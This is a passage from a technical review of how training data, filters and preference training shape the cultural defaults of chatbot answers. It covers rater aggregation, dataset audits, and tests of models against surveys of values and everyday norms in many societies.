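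Even if raters have no preference for familiar text, disagreement between them can lead a tuned model to favor the majority's answer more strongly than the raters do. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that if a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, the tuned model gives that answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and 80 percent of raters prefer one, the tuned model gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

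The starting model's imbalance matters more when $\beta$ is large. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyzes a starting model that gives one of two answers 99 percent of the time. If $\beta$ is 1 and 80 percent of raters prefer the rarer answer, the tuned model still gives that answer only about 4 percent of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned model would give it more than 99.9 percent of the time. So a developer who changes $\beta$ may only be choosing whether the model gives the answer most common on the web or the one most raters prefer.

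Slocum and colleagues propose a separate setting for variety, which can make a model's answers match the split among raters. Zhang and colleagues ask a finished chatbot for five answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Both methods may bring back *b* and *c*, but neither on its own directs them to the people in B and C. Sharpening also reduces variety within a society, even when the context is known. An exponent of 2 would turn the 80/20 split within C into 94/6.

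Real chatbots may not follow these formulas closely. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a training method's effect on variety depends on the data. Companies also use models in place of human raters, and those models may not share the human bias to the same degree. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that post-training made two small models' stories more predictable but barely changed how much the models favored predictable stories when acting as judges.

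### When raters from different contexts share one score

So far the model has had to choose between three local answers. Now it can also give a fourth, *g*, which recommends "a thoughtful gift that suits the couple". This matches no one's custom exactly, but it wouldn't offend anyone. Whether preference training favors *g* depends on how it combines the ratings of people who disagree.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the model that learns the scores. In its example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less,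 which seriously harms the students who need it.

The usual method shows raters two answers at a time and fits a score $u$ to each answer so that the probability of preferring $y$ to $z$ is

$$\frac{e^{u(y)}}{e^{u(y)} + e^{u(z)}}$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their rank on each ballot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda count. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between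 randomly chosen pairs and lets each answer's score vary freely.

Suppose everyone likes the local answer best and the generic one second, with these full rankings:

- raters from A: *a*, *g*, *b*, *c*
- raters from B: *b*, *g*, *a*, *c*
- raters from C: *c*, *g*, *a*, *b*

If first to fourth place earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, *g* always averages 2. Answer *a* gets 3 points from raters in A and 1 from everyone else, so it averages 1 plus twice the fraction of raters who are in A. The totals for three groups of raters are as follows.

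| Raters from A, B and C | *a* | *b* | *c* | *g* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 2.40 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 2.00 | *a* |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.75 | 2.00 | *g* |
| One third each | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 | *g* |

Context A's answer wins if A supplies more than half of the raters. If every context supplies less than half, the generic answer wins. Hiring more raters in the same proportions doesn't change the result. Recruiting a perfectly balanced group does, but it replaces an answer that suits A with a generic one that is nobody's first choice.

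Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of Borda's rule, which rewards broad acceptability and may favor bland answers over distinctive ones. A different voting rule wouldn't necessarily help. When every context has less than half of the raters, *g* also beats each local answer in a straight majority vote. It would therefore win when developers reduce the ratings of each pair to a majority verdict before fitting scores, as some do. It would also win under Nash learning, a newer method that compares whole models by how often people prefer their answers, provided that nothing ties the model to its starting point. All these methods look for one answer for all three contexts.

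More comparisons can't recover all the information lost when context is hidden. Suppose hearing about the Pell Grant gives 10 units of benefit to the 20 percent of students who could use it and annoys each of the others by 1 unit. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 1.2 units per student, yet 80 percent of comparisons favor the answer that omits it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. Recording which ratings came from the same person would add information. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is.

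*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the wedding example, the ranges would show that people disagree about *a* and agree about *g*. On a real dataset that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the text of the answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 percent when the researchers kept the two kinds of rating apart. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the share of harmful replies that the scoring model preferred to safe ones from about 25 to 13 percent. This is a sensible precaution against harm, but it would make answers blander. Since *g* never scores below 2, this ranking would put it above *a* even with 70 percent of raters in A.

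A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will give an answer often. Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of answers without computing separate scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that under DPO, the Borda ranking describes how much training raises or lowers each answer's probability, and that this ranking depends on which alternatives the raters saw. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) therefore treats the starting model as part of the voting rule. The final probabilities follow the Borda order if the starting model gives every answer equal probability, but otherwise they may not.

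For example, in the 40/35/25 group of raters, the usual fitted scores put *g* ahead of *a* by about 0.22. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of *g* against *a* by about nine, so a model that initially gave *a* seventy times as often as *g* would still mostly give *a*. At $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is in the billions, and the same model would almost always give *g*.

### What each kind of data would change

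More of the same web text improves answers when the model already knows or can guess the context, but it does not change the default answer the model gives when the context is unclear.

Adding languages changes what the model can infer from a question. If people in C write in their own language, a question in that language is almost enough to identify C. If B and C share a language, a question in it gives a mixture of about 67 percent *b* and 33 percent *c*. French speakers in Senegal are in this position. The default for questions in English may not change at all, because the new documents are in another language.

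The effect of adding text about neglected places depends on whom it was written for. Doubling the number of unlabeled documents from C, by adding text in which people from C talk to each other, would change the mixture from 70/20/10 to about 64/18/18. After squaring, that becomes 86/7/7. An encyclopedia article usually begins by naming the place it describes, so training on thousands of sentences like "at weddings in C, guests bring food" teaches a model how to answer questions that mention C but has little effect on its answers to questions that don't.

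Cultural examples in post-training can work faster, because they come late and the datasets are small. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction penalty as pretraining, so the mixture formula still applies, with shares of example answers replacing shares of web text. If nine in ten example answers to wedding questions are generic, the best predictor will give a generic answer nine times in ten. Examples in which the answer changes with the asker's situation would teach the model to use clues about that situation. Cultural ratings help if the scoring model also receives the context. The single election then becomes three, with *a*, *b* and *c* each winning in its own context, and more ratings make each result more reliable.

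Labels divide the training mixture into its parts, but the benefit depends on having a label or good clues when someone uses the model. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial languages and tested them without labels. Given only the first five symbols of a string, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 percent of the time, against 7 percent for one trained with three labels per text. Given 25 symbols, the model trained with labels did slightly better. A developer who labels web pages by country for training may therefore also have to supply the country when the model is used, or risk worse answers to short questions.

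### Where the assumptions may fail

A real model has limited capacity. Because A's documents are seven times as common as C's, mistakes about A add seven times as much to the training loss as equally bad mistakes about C, so a small model may never learn C's customs properly. *MAPLE* (2026) attributes one global model's weaker predictions of regional text, compared with separate regional models, to the regions sharing a limited number of parameters. If limited capacity is the problem, a larger model could improve answers about C without any new text. Size may also affect how well a model uses clues. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on artificial text, larger models learned better from examples in the prompt even when their pretraining error was no lower.

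The example also treats the contexts as separate, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Learning from A that guests bring gifts may help the model with C, while learning that the gifts come from a list may hurt. Holliday and colleagues deliberately leave such spillovers out of their analysis. In practice, a rating that favors one answer can change the probability of similar answers. Halpern and colleagues report that tying scores together in this way can make a scoring model rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater.

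Most real questions contain at least a few clues, so the pure 70/20/10 mixture should be rare. Missing clues don't easily explain the finding that chatbots infer cultural context and then don't apply it. That finding fits better with post-training that rewarded one kind of answer regardless of the clues.

A chatbot can also ask where the wedding is. With the 70/20/10 weights, guessing *a* is wrong 30 percent of the time, so asking is worthwhile if the nuisance of a question is less than 30 percent of the harm of a wrong answer. But pretraining teaches a model to ask only about as often as people do in similar text, and raters who compare single replies never see the better answer that would follow the question. If raters in every context ranked this question second, behind their own local answer, it would win under the same conditions as *g*. Whether preference training produces a bland answer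 or a useful question then depends on which one raters prefer.

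## Audits of training data: which places and cultures the text describes

The wedding example used hypothetical shares, with 70 percent of the relevant text coming from one context and 10 percent from another. The real shares are hard to measure because auditors have to infer a place from a text's web address, its words, or the country of the organization that released the data. These clues measure different things, so two audits can disagree and both be correct.

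### Every region is there, in very unequal amounts

The largest audit, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), covers 30.9 billion web documents from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections for pretraining. It sorted the documents by region using only their web addresses. An ending such as ".ke" suggests Kenya, and "en-gb" inside an address suggests Britain. For many sites with neutral endings such as ".com", a table built from earlier crawls supplied the most likely country. This method assigned a region to 26 percent of the documents. The audit also sorted text into 14 cultural categories, including knowledge, artifacts and several kinds of values. Each of 19 world regions had at least 50 documents in every category, although the amount of text differed more than a hundredfold between regions.

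An earlier version of the analysis used only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to be missing. When the researchers restored the rest, English text from the affected regions grew by a factor of 46 to 56. The larger crawl therefore contained far more text from small places, but their share of the total stayed roughly the same, much as the critics' arithmetic implies.

The gaps are bigger when documents are divided by both language and country. The researchers found 1.33 billion documents in English from Britain and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. A count of documents can also exaggerate how much a model could learn about a place. In about a third of the language-country combinations that the researchers analyzed by topic, a single website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 of these combinations, one website supplied every document, and it was typically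 a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.

The regional counts are rough, and the cultural categories are rougher. Even among the most trustworthy region labels, only 41 percent matched the country declared in the page's code. On a sample of topics, the automatic category matched the one two human annotators had settled on in just 22 percent of cases. British English also came out as the largest group, ahead of American English, probably because many British sites end in ".uk" while most American ones end in ".com". This would leave much American text among the 74 percent of documents without a region.

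### The culture funnel

Sahu and colleagues examined the text itself, using Command A, a Cohere language model, to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets for culture, subject, task and place. A sample could count as cultural for dealing with traditions, values, social situations or stereotypes, or just for mentioning something local, such as a wedding budget in rupees. The table gives the cultural share for seven of the datasets and leaves out the other three, which are tests or collections built specifically around culture.

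| Dataset | Use | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | supervised fine-tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | reasoning training | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | supervised fine-tuning, written by volunteers | 68% |
| PRISM | preference training, crowdsourced | 50% |
| ShareLM | real conversations submitted by users | 24% |

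Sahu and colleagues call the drop in cultural content from web pages to post-training data a "culture funnel" and attribute much of it to mathematics and code. Mathematics makes up 89 percent of OpenThoughts and 42 percent of Dolci, compared with less than 0.1 percent of the CulturaX sample. Only 0.6 percent of the mathematics in OpenThoughts and 3.4 percent of that in Dolci received a cultural tag. Code makes up another 5 percent of OpenThoughts and 8 percent of Dolci, and is almost never cultural. Because the researchers left out the parts of Dolci on coding and software tools, the cultural share of the full Dolci dataset is probably below 12 percent.

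Calculations from the published figures show that subject matter explains only part of the gap. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own share of culturally tagged prompts within each subject, its overall share would rise from 12 to about 26 percent. If CulturaX had Dolci's mix, its share would fall from 65 to about 35 percent. The mix of subjects therefore accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of the difference, depending on the calculation. The rest arises within subjects. In the humanities, for example, 88 percent of CulturaX pages had a cultural tag, compared with 49 percent of Dolci prompts.

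Some of that remaining difference probably comes from the method. Command A processed whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens from CulturaX, but only the user's side of the post-training examples. A long article is more likely than a one-line question to mention a festival or a currency. Comparing prompts with prompts is fairer. Real users' conversations in ShareLM had a cultural share of 24 percent, twice Dolci's, while the share for web pages was more than five times Dolci's. Short prompts can also be highly cultural, since Aya's share was 68 percent. The shortage in post-training data therefore looks real but, outside reasoning data, smaller than the funnel suggests.

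The cultural share also doesn't fall at every stage, although the paper describes a consistent decline. Developers use preference data after supervised fine-tuning, but UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, has a higher cultural share than Dolci, a fine-tuning dataset. Only 4 percent of UltraFeedback is mathematics, which raises its overall share. Within the humanities and social sciences, its cultural shares are lower than Dolci's. The datasets also come from different projects, so the table doesn't show how the share changes during any one model's training.

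People often disagree about what counts as cultural. For each of seven languages or scripts, three native speakers tagged 100 prompts from the Aya Dataset. Their agreement on the culture tag ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Command A's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. These figures also count disagreements about the kind of culture, such as values or social situations, so people may agree more on whether a prompt is cultural at all. Errors of this size could hardly produce the gap between 65 percent and 0.8 percent, but they make the difference between 12 and 18 percent much less certain.

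The tagging rules also affect the counts, because a translation request can be tagged as cultural whatever the passage is about, and 95 percent of them were. There were only 4,037 requests for local information, where an all-purpose answer is least useful, among 4.6 million post-training prompts and user conversations. Only 3 percent of the medical questions were tagged as cultural.

### More languages bring more places

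Sahu and colleagues tested the effect of more languages by starting with the English part of each dataset and adding the other languages one at a time, from largest to smallest. The number of places described kept rising, but the cultural share soon stopped growing. That share depended more on how developers had gathered the data than on how many languages it contained. For instance, developers often add languages to sets of mathematics problems by translating them, which doesn't describe any new places.

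Within a language, a few countries usually dominate the text. Among the Portuguese samples in CulturaX that had both a cultural tag and a place, 74 percent described Brazil and 11 percent Portugal. The United States, Spain and France followed with about 1 percent each. Angola and Mozambique did not reach the top five, although Portuguese is the official language of both and each has more than 30 million people. Spain accounted for 32 percent of the Spanish samples and Mexico for 13 percent, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Arabic was more evenly spread, with Egypt first at 19 percent. Adding Portuguese text in these proportions would teach a model a good deal about Brazil but do little for a user in Luanda who didn't mention Angola.

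India appears more often than any other country in the cultural samples of both CulturaX and Dolci, which complicates the view that Western countries dominate training data. Sampling may partly explain India's lead in CulturaX, because the researchers took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language regardless of its size, which favors a country with many written languages. In the English documents alone, the United States leads with 18 percent and India follows with 8 percent. But India also leads in Dolci, which the researchers did not sample this way. Other parts of the world fit the view of Western dominance better. Sahu and colleagues note in a summary of the work that only one country each from Africa, South America and North America made CulturaX's top 50.

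Counts of places can also miss text that takes its setting for granted. Command A was supposed to name a place only when a sample depended on one. A blog post about choosing wedding gifts from a store's list might therefore count as having no location, even if the writer and intended readers were American. Such text teaches a model its default answers. India could be the most frequently named place in the data while the model's replies to questions that name no place still reflected American habits.

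### Growth without a change in shares

A single audit can't show whether the balance is improving. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, examined 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists commonly use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

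Here $x_i$ is the amount of data from country $i$, $n$ is the number of countries and $\bar{x}$ is the average amount per country. The coefficient is 0 if every country contributes equally and approaches 1 if a single country contributes nearly everything. It depends only on each country's share of the data, so multiplying every country's contribution by ten leaves it unchanged.

By 2024 the datasets covered more than 600 languages, and their makers came from 67 countries. Both numbers had risen steadily, but the Gini coefficient for the makers' countries had not changed significantly since 2013. It stood at 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. Organizations in North America and Europe had produced 93 percent of the text tokens, and those in Africa and South America less than 0.2 percent. The spread of languages hardly improved either. A few large multilingual projects made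 it more even for a time, but most later datasets were in a single language. Only the balance between language families in text improved.

These figures show who makes datasets, and the text portion covers only post-training data. If a Canadian company collected prompts from volunteers in Nigeria, the audit would count the dataset as Canadian. The result is good evidence that control over public datasets remains concentrated, but weaker evidence about which places those datasets describe. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that private datasets could differ.

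Some of the recent growth also comes from text written by other models. In 2020, these datasets contained less than 0.1 percent as much synthetic text as text from online encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia. By 2024, the figure was 10 percent. OpenAI's models produced much of the synthetic text. If those models gave flattened answers, a developer who trained on their output would add more data but pass the same fault on to the new model.

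### What filters remove

Developers filter the pages they crawl before training on them. *GneissWeb* (2025) explains that the developers of the English FineWeb collection blocked adult sites, kept pages that a classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, discarded repetitive and badly formed pages, and removed near-duplicates within each crawl. A stricter edition keeps only the pages that another classifier rates as educational, which cuts 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Developers choose such filters largely by their effect on benchmark scores. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a rival filter trained to favor examples of following instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. Models trained on the educational pages scored higher on academic tests, while those trained on the rival set scored higher on tests of common sense.

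*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how filters treat different places. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to find out who ran them and where, then applied ten filters to another page from each site. Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. Removing the 5 percent of pages that scored lowest on one language classifier removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained many foreign names or product names, which caused the classifier to score them too low. Asian pages still scored lowest on every language filter after the study controlled for subject and length.

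Scores from the writing-quality filters depended more on a page's subject than on its region. For example, filters trained to recognize pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave higher scores to news sites. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's income and its pages' scores. Earlier research found that GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to American high school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. A filter may therefore favor better-off people within a country without favoring rich countries.

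A single mild filter has a modest effect on the balance between regions. One set of rules that Lucy and colleagues tested removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia and 26 percent of those from Northern Europe, which lowers the amount of text from Eastern Asia relative to Northern Europe by about 7 percent. That is small compared with the more than hundredfold differences between regions that Al Ghussin and colleagues found. Several filters in a row could have a larger effect, and one that discards nine-tenths of the text could have a much larger one. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, and only on English text.

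Language classifiers are unreliable for many dialects and smaller languages, and some quality filters keep text that a small model trained on Wikipedia can predict well. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), this combination effectively filters out minority dialects and low-resource languages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that public pretraining corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, a variety of English.

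In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters for offensive content on English sentences from a web crawl, including the banned-word list that Bender and colleagues criticized. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the content that the filters flagged. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the banned-word list caught 99 percent of those mentioning Central Americans and 46 percent of those mentioning Western Europeans. These percentages don't measure how much of all writing about Central Americans the list would remove.

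Removing duplicates could raise or lower neglected places' share of the data. It removes extra copies of text that many sites repeat, such as press releases, and keeps a local blogger's unique post. But if duplicates are removed only within each crawl, a page that crawlers revisit for years can remain in the data many times, which probably favors established sites. None of these studies measured the effect by region.

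The best evidence that filtering training data changes what a model learns comes from models trained on pairs of images and text. Pouget and colleagues (2024), reviewed in *FineVision* (2025), found that keeping only English pairs weakened a model's cultural understanding and its performance for poorer groups, but raised its scores on Western-centric tests.

### Tracing answers back to documents

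All these audits describe what a model could learn, but Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, compared a model's answers with the documents it had trained on. They used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining corpus is public and searchable. For each of 110 cultures, they had the model complete food prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times, and similar clothing prompts 300 times. They then searched the corpus for every food or garment the model named.

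A document counted as linking kimonos to Japan if it mentioned the two close enough together for the model to see both at once, and mentioned Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. A document that mentioned Japan somewhat less often also counted if kimonos and Japan appeared within two sentences of each other. Japan's score was the share of all documents mentioning kimonos that linked them to Japan. The researchers calculated the same score for every other culture whose answers had included kimonos. If a culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they classed the item as memorized for that culture. For items that came up in only a few cultures, they chose the culture with the highest score, provided it was above a minimum.

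Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorized items, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The average culture had about 11 memorized foods but only 2 memorized garments, and 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorized garments. The model also named one culture's items in answers about another, such as kimonos for Koreans. The more text the corpus had about a culture's food or clothing, the more often that culture's items appeared in answers about other cultures.

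Generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and T-shirts, which came up for at least half of the cultures, appeared in 79 percent of the answers about food and 91 percent of those about clothing. Memorized items averaged 4 percent for food and under 1 percent for clothing. The share of memorized foods ranged from zero for Trinidad to 42 percent for Mexico. Nearly all the generic garments were at least 1,000 times as common in the corpus as the memorized ones. Because the prompts named the culture, missing context can't explain this sameness.

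If these frequency ratios drive the answers, adding text about neglected places could help, but adding more of the same web text would leave the ratios unchanged. A generic answer can also be right. People in most countries do wear T-shirts, and the study didn't compare the model's answers with what people eat and wear.

The link between documents and memorized items is also partly a product of the method, because a culture with more documents has more chances to pass the test for memorization, even if it has no more influence on the model. In a separate check that gives the classification some support, 257 people born in eight of the countries said which items were typical of their own culture. Their answers matched the memorized items fairly well for clothing and less well for food.

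Even a perfect match between documents and answers would not show that one caused the other. A country with more web pages may also have more famous dishes, more restaurants abroad and more speakers of a widely used language, and any of these could make its food easier for a model to learn. OLMo-7B is also a base model, and post-training can change which of the things a model has learned appear in its answers. To establish a cause, researchers would have to train the same model twice, changing only the number of documents about Trinidad, and ask both versions what the neighbor from Trinidad eats for dinner.

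## Tests of chatbot answers against what people in different societies say

To tell whether a generic answer such as "chicken" is flattened or correct, researchers need data on what people in each society do or think, which they usually get from international surveys. They ask a model the survey questions, with or without naming a country, and compare its answers with national averages.

### A map of values

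Much later work builds on *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024), which compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The ten questions included whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use the same questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

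When the prompt asked for the answers of "an average human being", all five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and farthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. Naming the country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer to the survey results for 71 percent of countries. For Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36. But the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland.

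The Finnish result shows why a small distance between a model's answers and a country's is poor evidence that the model knows that country. A model that gives everyone the same answers will be close to some country by chance, and GPT-4o's answers were close to Finland's when the prompt named no country. When the prompt asked it to answer as a Finn, its answers were less like those of real Finns. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming the country also improves the match for models whose parameters anyone can download. Software that searched for better prompts improved the average match further but still failed for some countries.

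### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A distance on a map doesn't separate errors about how much societies differ from errors about which ones differ. Eriksson and colleagues measured the two separately. Their human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios in 2023 and 2024. Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviors, such as arguing, singing or kissing, with one of 10 situations, such as a party or a public park. Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers named a society and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating its people would give. They repeated each question five times and averaged the answers.

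A made-up example with four societies shows how the two measures work. The spread ratio measures compression, and a value of 1 means the estimates vary as much as the survey averages do.

| | A | B | C | D | Spread ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey averages | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| One model's estimates | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Another model's estimates | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

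The four real models did badly on both measures. The average spread ratio was 0.43 for GPT-5.4, 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.49 for GPT-5. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random error in the survey and in the models' answers explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54 and the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

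Within a society, the models' estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87. The models didn't avoid extreme ratings either, since their ratings within a society were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's. In effect, they gave nearly the same fairly good list of norms for each of the 90 societies, and the small changes they made between societies were often wrong.

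Some of the compression may be a sensible response to uncertainty. Someone who knows little about how societies differ makes smaller errors by guessing near the average. If a set of estimates correlates with the truth at $r$, the squared error is smallest when their spread is $r$ times the real spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates had a correlation of 0.33 and a spread 0.47 times the real one, so stretching them to match the real spread would generally make them less accurate. A developer would first have to improve the model's knowledge of which societies differ.

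The models' answers matched people's much better for some behaviors than for others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other three models. The models did best on behaviors that survey respondents thought a critic would call vulgar, even after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how much societies disagreed about each scenario. They suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. A guidebook might warn visitors against kissing in public, but it is less likely to say where people frown on reading a newspaper. If that is the reason, more web text would help mainly with differences that people already spell out. But the study covered only 15 behaviors, and nobody counted how often the training data discuss each one.

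### Local languages and local norms

The human respondents answered in their own languages, while the models received English prompts. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in the survey languages for 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, but the spread grew more than the accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

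Another experiment helps to explain the mismatch. The researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. GPT-5.4's spread ratio averaged about 0.36 when all four questions were in the same language, and 0.75 when each question was in the language of the country it was about. Nearly all the extra variation therefore came from switching languages. It made the answers match the real differences between countries better in only two of the four models. A model's answers can thus look less flattened simply because the same question produces different numbers in different languages.

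Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers calculated how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries each model reproduced, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. Every prompt named the country, so missing context can't explain the failure. One pair of countries is limited evidence, but it suggests that adding Arabic text regardless of its origin would not teach a model how Algerians differ from Saudis.

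### The default and the better-documented countries

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the defaults were not especially close to Americans' actual survey ratings. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their actual ratings were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

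If a shortage of text caused the errors, models should do best on rich countries, which produce the most text. Errors were smaller in societies with a higher Human Development Index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy (correlations between −0.52 and −0.77). More developed societies also tend to have more typical norms and average ratings that vary more from one scenario to another, and both features were associated with smaller errors. After the researchers adjusted for them, most of the link with development disappeared, and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 no statistically significant link remained. The adjustment may have removed part of a real effect, because development and the variation in ratings are closely related.

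A comparison by region raises the same doubt. The models reproduced 18 to 29 percent of Western societies' departures from the world average (counting all of Europe as Western), compared with 18 to 33 percent for African societies and 26 to 44 percent for Asian ones. Western societies had no advantage, but their norms may be closer to the average, and small departures are harder to detect.

By contrast, *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented health attitudes more faithfully for internet users, for people with more education and income, and for countries where more people are online. The study attributes this mainly to data availability. That is plausible, but groups that are online more also differ in other ways, and the norms study shows how much such differences can matter.

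Eriksson and colleagues don't claim to know why the models compress differences between societies. A model may lack information about a society, or it may have the information but fail to use it when asked for a rating. It may also get the direction of a difference right, such as Jordanians being stricter than Swedes about some behavior, but get the size wrong. Their test cannot separate these explanations, and more data would directly address only the lack of information.

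### Advice on personal dilemmas

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice about their parents than for an estimate of a survey average. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this kind of advice with ten dilemmas about matters such as an arranged marriage, a degree course the student hates and a manager's bad decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered prompts representing users from ten countries. Some prompts were in English and others in a main language of the country, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

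Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with figures from the World Values Survey and concluded that the advice was too individualist by 0.76 points on average. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey figures, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes.

The survey figures are the weak part of this result. The audit compares advice about arranged and unhappy marriages with survey item Q45, which it labels as attitudes to divorce, and advice about a wife's career with item Q75, which it labels as gender roles. But the World Values Survey entry for the United States (2024) lists Q45 as "Greater respect for authority", and the World Values Survey entry for Germany (2023) lists Q75 as confidence in universities. If the audit used the items it names, it compared advice about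 marriage with opinions about authority and universities. These three dilemmas also produced the largest gaps.

The audit's scale is also a problem. In the audit, China scores exactly 1.00 for attitudes to authority and Mexico exactly 5.00. According to the audit, such values mean that a country's average lies at the end of the survey's response scale, but that could happen only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. The figures look more like positions relative to other countries. If so, subtracting them from scores for how individualist a piece of advice is doesn't give a meaningful gap for any country.

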